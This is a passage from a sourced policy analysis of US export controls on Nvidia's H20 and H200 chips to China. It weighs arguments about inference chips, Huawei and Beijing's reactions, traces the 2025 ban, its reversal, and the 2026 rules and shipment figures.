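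Later evidence gives Ginn some support. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, even though they judged those countries dominant in chips. Brookings puts Chinese models months behind the best American ones and attributes the gap to a lack of computing power. On either view, the controls have not given the United States a lead of several years in models.

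The export controls may still have made a difference. Allen found some merit in the view that DeepSeek showed the controls had failed to restrain China, but rejected the idea that large numbers of advanced chips were unnecessary. A company that has learned to do more with each chip also gains more from additional chips. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that DeepSeek again called computing power its main limitation in December 2025, almost a year after releasing the model that made it famous for efficiency.

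### Leicht's strategic case

Leicht focuses on how Beijing would interpret a ban. He argues that China had adapted to controls that targeted its frontier models rather than its economy. China worked on its own training chips and, under its "AI+" plans, set out to use AI throughout the economy, which takes a lot of inference but few training chips.

A ban on inference chips threatens that plan. Chinese officials would have reason to wonder what Washington might restrict next. Leicht suggests it could be chips for advanced manufacturing, access to American models over the internet, or electrical equipment. As more of the economy comes to depend on AI, it also becomes harder to limit AI use without limiting overall growth.

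Leicht then argues that China could not respond just by competing harder economically, because it is already doing about as much as it can. It might instead turn to measures it has so far avoided, such as sabotaging American AI projects, putting AI development under state control, restricting more materials or older types of chips, or speeding up its plans for Taiwan. He admits that he cannot predict which, but argues that the United States is ahead in a mostly commercial race and has more to lose than China from a change in the rules.

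He adds that the benefit to China would be temporary, because Chinese factories will eventually meet the country's demand for inference whatever Washington does. In the meantime, selling H20s would delay when Chinese chips, software and models start to develop together. Leicht suspects that AI deployment today is not very valuable. If so, the delay could be worth more to the United States than the extra inference is to China.

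The premise about American aims is disputable. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire describes the 2022 controls as an attempt to hinder China's ability to "develop or run AI models at scale". If running models was always a target, banning the H20 closed a gap in the policy rather than changing it. But Leicht's argument depends less on what American officials intended than on what Beijing believed, and Nvidia had sold the H20 openly for more than a year.

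There is some evidence that chip policy can provoke Beijing. According to the Rhodium Group, China held back licenses for rare earths and magnets in 2025 after BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate American rules, which threatened production lines around the world. But that warning was about Chinese chips. The H20 ban came in the middle of a trade war, on the same day that Washington raised tariffs on China to 125 percent, so its effect is hard to isolate. Beijing later discouraged purchases of the H20, which also makes it less likely that China would have taken great risks to keep buying it.

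Leicht considers two ways to stop the sales without appearing to attack China's economy. The first is to present the controls as a limit on China's total computing power, since H20s free other chips for training. He thinks Beijing would still take this as an attempt to hold back growth, because both governments see computing power as a foundation of the future economy. The second is to rent H20s to Chinese companies from data centers abroad. He likes this idea but doubts it would reassure a government that did not want its economy to depend on machines Washington could switch off.

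The objection to selling the H20 that Grunewald takes most seriously is that it would help China export its own chips. The administration wants the rest of the world to build on American AI technology. China can compete for those customers only with its own chips, and it is unlikely to export many while its own companies are short of them. Every H20 sold to China therefore frees roughly one Huawei chip for sale abroad.

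Developments in 2026 fit this objection well. HardverFokusz.hu reported that Xu said Huawei could not fully meet demand and planned almost no exports, although the company was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. McGuire found no large AI data center outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. The shortage seems to be keeping Huawei's chips in China, and selling H20s would relieve it. Someone who favors the sales in order to spread American technology has to explain why relieving the shortage would not matter.

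### If superintelligence is not near

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) makes a different argument for looser controls. If AI will soon surpass people at all mental tasks, a lead of a few years could be decisive and might justify strict controls. If not, strict controls would make the United States give up a large market for a temporary advantage. The commentary takes the second view because scaling up AI "seems to have hit a wall". It was responding to the approval of the H200, but its reasoning applies even more easily to the weaker H20.

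That premise has not held up. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced its reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March, the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). That month, Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Computing power still partly explained such progress. Google credited it, along with organizational investment, for the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

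Fast progress does not prove that superintelligence is close. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to take until 2050 to outperform top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations, assuming it did so this century. The experts answered in April and May, before the autumn's results. So the conclusion could still be right, but its defenders would need a better reason than a plateau in AI progress.

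Inference chips would still matter after a plateau. According to the commentary, future gains were likely to come from useful applications, which companies need inference to run. The H20 would then matter less for frontier models and more for economic competition.

### What Grunewald's reply leaves open

Grunewald's argument directly counters the claim that the H20 is too old or too specialized to matter. It also counters the part of the DeepSeek argument that treats efficiency as a substitute for chips. His work on HBM also supports the short-run reply to the Huawei argument.

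Grunewald's reply does not settle whether sales would weaken Huawei in the long run, keep developers on CUDA or avoid a dangerous reaction from Beijing. It even strengthens Leicht's concern, because the more a country's AI depends on inference, the more a ban on inference chips looks like an attack on its economy, and the more its government will want a domestic supplier.

The United States could also cap H20 sales instead of banning them or leaving them unlimited. In a discussion of the H200, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the important question was whether China would get a few hundred thousand chips or several million. The same is true of the H20, because both the harm that Grunewald describes and the help to Huawei's exports grow with the number sold. A small quota would limit both, but it would also bring Nvidia less revenue and do little to keep Chinese developers on its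 software.

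## How the 2025 ban and its reversal bear on the argument

The US government stopped H20 sales to China, allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and then approved a much stronger chip, but it never settled on a quota for the H20. Few chips of either kind reached China after April 2025, because the Chinese government rejected most of them.

### The license requirement of April 2025

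In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had orders pending for about 1.3 million H20s worth more than $16 billion. IFP estimated that China already had about a million, so the orders would have more than doubled its stock. To block the orders, IFP proposed that BIS apply the existing rule against exporting chips for use in a Chinese supercomputer, which it could do by sending Nvidia a letter instead of writing a new regulation.

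On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export H20s to China or to companies headquartered there. On April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. IFP later described this as a finding that the exports violated the supercomputer rule, but the government had cited only a risk.

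The official reason therefore does not show that Washington had accepted the argument about inference. The scope of the requirement comes closer to showing this, though it also fits the official reason. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the speed of its links, or a combination of the two. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that it also covered AMD's MI308. Memory bandwidth, which the 2022 and 2023 limits had left out, is the H20's main strength at inference, but supercomputers also need fast memory and fast links.

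Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on chips and supplies it could no longer use. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the eventual charge was $4.5 billion. In the same quarter it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s, compared with $3 billion to $4 billion in a typical quarter of 2024. At the price of the pending orders, that is about 370,000 chips in roughly ten weeks, so Chinese companies had good stocks of H20s when the ban began.

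### A reversal that delivered few chips

Jensen Huang announced in Beijing on July 15 that the United States had approved the H20 for sale again, though the license requirement stayed in place and the government had promised only to grant licenses. Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick both linked the decision to trade talks over rare earths. This rationale did not address the supercomputer risk the government had cited in April. Huang recommended the H20 for its high memory bandwidth, which he said suited Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi.

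The licenses came in August, on the unusual condition that Nvidia and AMD give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales. The companies agreed to this after Huang met with Trump, the Colorado broadcaster KRDO reported. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia warned investors that any such request could expose it to lawsuits.

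KRDO attributes the lack of H20 shipments in Nvidia's second quarter to a lack of rules for the payment. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the quarter ended on July 27 and Nvidia dated the licenses to August in a filing that Capital Brief quotes. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to Chinese customers for the quarter, but it sold about $650 million worth of the chip elsewhere, even though the H20 was designed for China.

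By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Kress had said Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the third quarter if geopolitical tensions eased, but it sold about $50 million worth. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), she told investors that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. At the earlier price, $50 million buys about 4,000 chips, or 0.3 percent of those in the pending orders.

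### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. BIS turned this into a rule on January 13, 2026. It had presumed it would refuse such exports, but now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. IFP had asked BIS to add memory bandwidth to its limits. The new rule did so, but it loosened the controls, and its bandwidth limit is far above the H20's 4,000 gigabytes per second.

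The 25 percent charge has a firmer legal basis than the earlier 15 percent one. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the rule requires a US laboratory to test the chips before they are exported, which lets the government collect a tariff when they enter the country. IAPS doubts that this would survive a court challenge, but also doubts that Nvidia or AMD would bring one.

IAPS estimated that companies could export up to 900,000 H200-equivalents under the rule, and that the ceiling would at first rise by about 150,000 each quarter. It compared this total to about two years of Chinese chip production. The comparison is uncertain because the production estimates it used range from about 227,000 to 606,000 Hopper-equivalents (chips of the H100 and H200 generation) per year, so the exports could represent between one and a half and four years of production. They would represent about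 one year on Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's output in 2026.

The H200 decision also allowed the sale of a chip that nobody can defend as only for running models, because it trains them as fast as an H100. Supporters have to argue that selling it is worthwhile even though it helps China build frontier models.

Beijing again limited the purchases. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the first H200s had reached ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had US permission for up to 100,000, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China. In its report for the quarter ending in July, Nvidia said that the Chinese government had restricted the sales and that it had shipped only a fraction of what its licenses allowed. Nvidia also had to absorb the whole tariff.

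Nvidia's figures give a rough count of deliveries. The table uses assumed prices of $12,300 per H20, the price in the pending orders, and $30,000 per H200, the price implied by IAPS's estimate of tariff revenue.

| Quarter ending | Chip | Reported sales | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 27, 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion | 370,000 |
| July 27, 2025 | H20 | none to China | 0 |
| October 26, 2025 | H20 | $50 million | 4,000 |
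| July 26, 2026 | H200 | under $0.9 billion | under 30,000 |
| October 25, 2026 | H200 and related chips | $2.4 billion | 80,000 |

The last two rows add up to at most about 110,000 H200s. That fits AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story in which a source said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. According to the same story, another 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, which is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than five times what Nvidia reported for these two quarters. Nvidia or its partners may still own them, or the sources may have overstated the number.

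If the stockpile is real, it explains much of the error in Grunewald's 2026 forecast. His figures imply that China would legally import about 740,000 H200s, which is close to the number delivered plus the number in storage. In that case, he was nearly right about how many chips left the United States but overestimated how many Beijing would let in.

### Where policy stood at the end of 2026

Nvidia stopped the H200 shipments in November 2026. Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, told investors on November 17 that the company had no plans to ship more. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The January rule remained in force, so the halt was Nvidia's decision, not a new ban.

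The day before, BIS had released a rule on renting chips abroad. Its stated purpose, quoted in Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), is to keep companies from circumventing the controls through data centers in third countries. The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. About 760 H200s reach that limit. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

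This rule uses TPP and applies only to chips in the two control categories for advanced computing, neither of which includes the H20. The rule therefore apparently still lets a foreign data center rent H20s to Chinese customers without a license, much as Leicht had suggested. BIS again left bandwidth out of its measure, nineteen months after the government restricted the H20 partly on the basis of its bandwidth.

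### Whether a shortage held China back

The loss of H20s lasted much longer than the three-month ban. Chinese companies bought almost none after April 2025, at first because of the US government and later mostly because of the Chinese government. The 1.3 million H20s in the pending orders had as much memory bandwidth as about 650,000 B300s, which is nearly as much inference capacity as Grunewald expected China to add in 2026. If inference chips matter as much as he argues, Chinese companies should have had trouble serving their users, and their new models should have come later or been weaker.

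Chinese AI companies had trouble serving users, but some of the best-known cases are weak evidence about the H20. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for almost three weeks in February 2025 because it was short of servers. The shortage followed the sudden popularity of R1 and came two months before the ban, when H20s were still legal. Zhipu limited new sign-ups in early 2026, but BIS had put the company on its Entity List, a list of restricted buyers, in January 2025. Zhipu could not have legally bought H20s from Nvidia without a special license, though it might have rented them from a Chinese cloud company.

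The complaints of Chinese cloud providers are more useful, because these companies had ordered the chips. In November 2025, Tencent said it would spend less on equipment that year than it had planned, and blamed the supply of AI chips. Alibaba said it could not add servers as fast as customers' orders grew. But American companies were short of capacity too. In the same month, Kress described the world's cloud companies as "sold out", so some of the Chinese shortage would probably have occurred without export controls.

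Prices are better evidence that the shortage was worse in China. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan there, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to the Reuters story on the Hong Kong stockpile. That is around $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server, when the chip alone should cost about $30,000. Buyers also want H200s for training, so these prices show a shortage of computing power in general. Orders for a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow, the RTX Pro 5500, are more closely tied to inference. According to the same story, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them for over $35 billion at list prices, more than twice what they were willing to spend on H20s in early 2025.

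An effect on the models is harder to find. In June 2025 The Information, a technology publication, reported that the shortage of Nvidia chips could make it difficult for Chinese cloud companies to offer DeepSeek's next model, R2. But DeepSeek had not finished R2, and Epoch AI attributes its difficulties to a failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips. This is stronger evidence for the view that training chips matter than for Grunewald's view. The Rhodium Group and Brookings judged that by 2026 Chinese models were at most months behind the best American ones. A severe shortage of inference chips should have left a larger gap, unless Chinese developers had other sources of computing power.

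Chinese companies had several other sources of computing power. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough chips in stock to train several more generations of models. Others rented chips abroad or bought smuggled ones. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in foreign data centers. It does not describe the signs, so the claim needs confirmation. It also cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Even if only half of that revenue came from computing power for Chinese customers, that half would exceed the value of all the H20s Nvidia failed to deliver.

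Strong Chinese models are therefore weak evidence against Grunewald. They show that Chinese developers kept up despite losing the H20, but not how those developers would have done without chips from other sources. Models from 2025 are also limited evidence because the effects take time to appear. Huang said in July 2025 that it can take up to nine months to get from an order to a working AI supercomputer, and developers would then have needed months to improve a model with it.

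### What Beijing's choices reveal

Beijing's policy could be read as supporting the deployment-only claim. The Information reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference where possible. Until April 2025, Washington had done the reverse, allowing sales of an inference chip to China while withholding the best training chips. If Chinese officials thought foreign inference chips were vital, they presumably would not discourage companies from using them.

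But a government that wants a domestic chip industry would protect the part of the market where its companies are most competitive, even if that caused a temporary shortage. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, gave a similar explanation for the H200 restrictions, according to Technopolis News. The companies' orders are better evidence of what the chips are worth to AI developers. In July 2025, Geopolitechs found that most people in the Chinese industry still considered the H20 the best choice for inference, although domestic companies had rushed to replace it during the ban.

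Beijing's restrictions also make it difficult to say what the American ban achieved. Grunewald's technical argument does not depend on which government caused the chip shortage, but an assessment of the policy depends heavily on it. If Beijing would have rejected the H20 anyway, a longer American ban would have changed little after August 2025.

The ban may have helped cause that rejection, though, by showing Chinese companies how suddenly Washington could cut them off. American officials' remarks about using the H20 to hold back Huawei also spread on Chinese social media and hurt Nvidia's reputation there, according to Geopolitechs. But in 2024, before either the ban or the remarks, Beijing had already adopted the energy-efficiency rules that excluded the H20.

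The November rule could be a better test. If BIS enforces it while Nvidia's H200 shipments remain stopped, Chinese developers will lose much of the computing power they rent abroad without gaining more at home. They could still turn to smuggled chips, Huawei's chips and the RTX Pro cards. The RTX Pro cards would be the closest substitute for the H20 because they are legal to buy and much better suited to running models than to training them.
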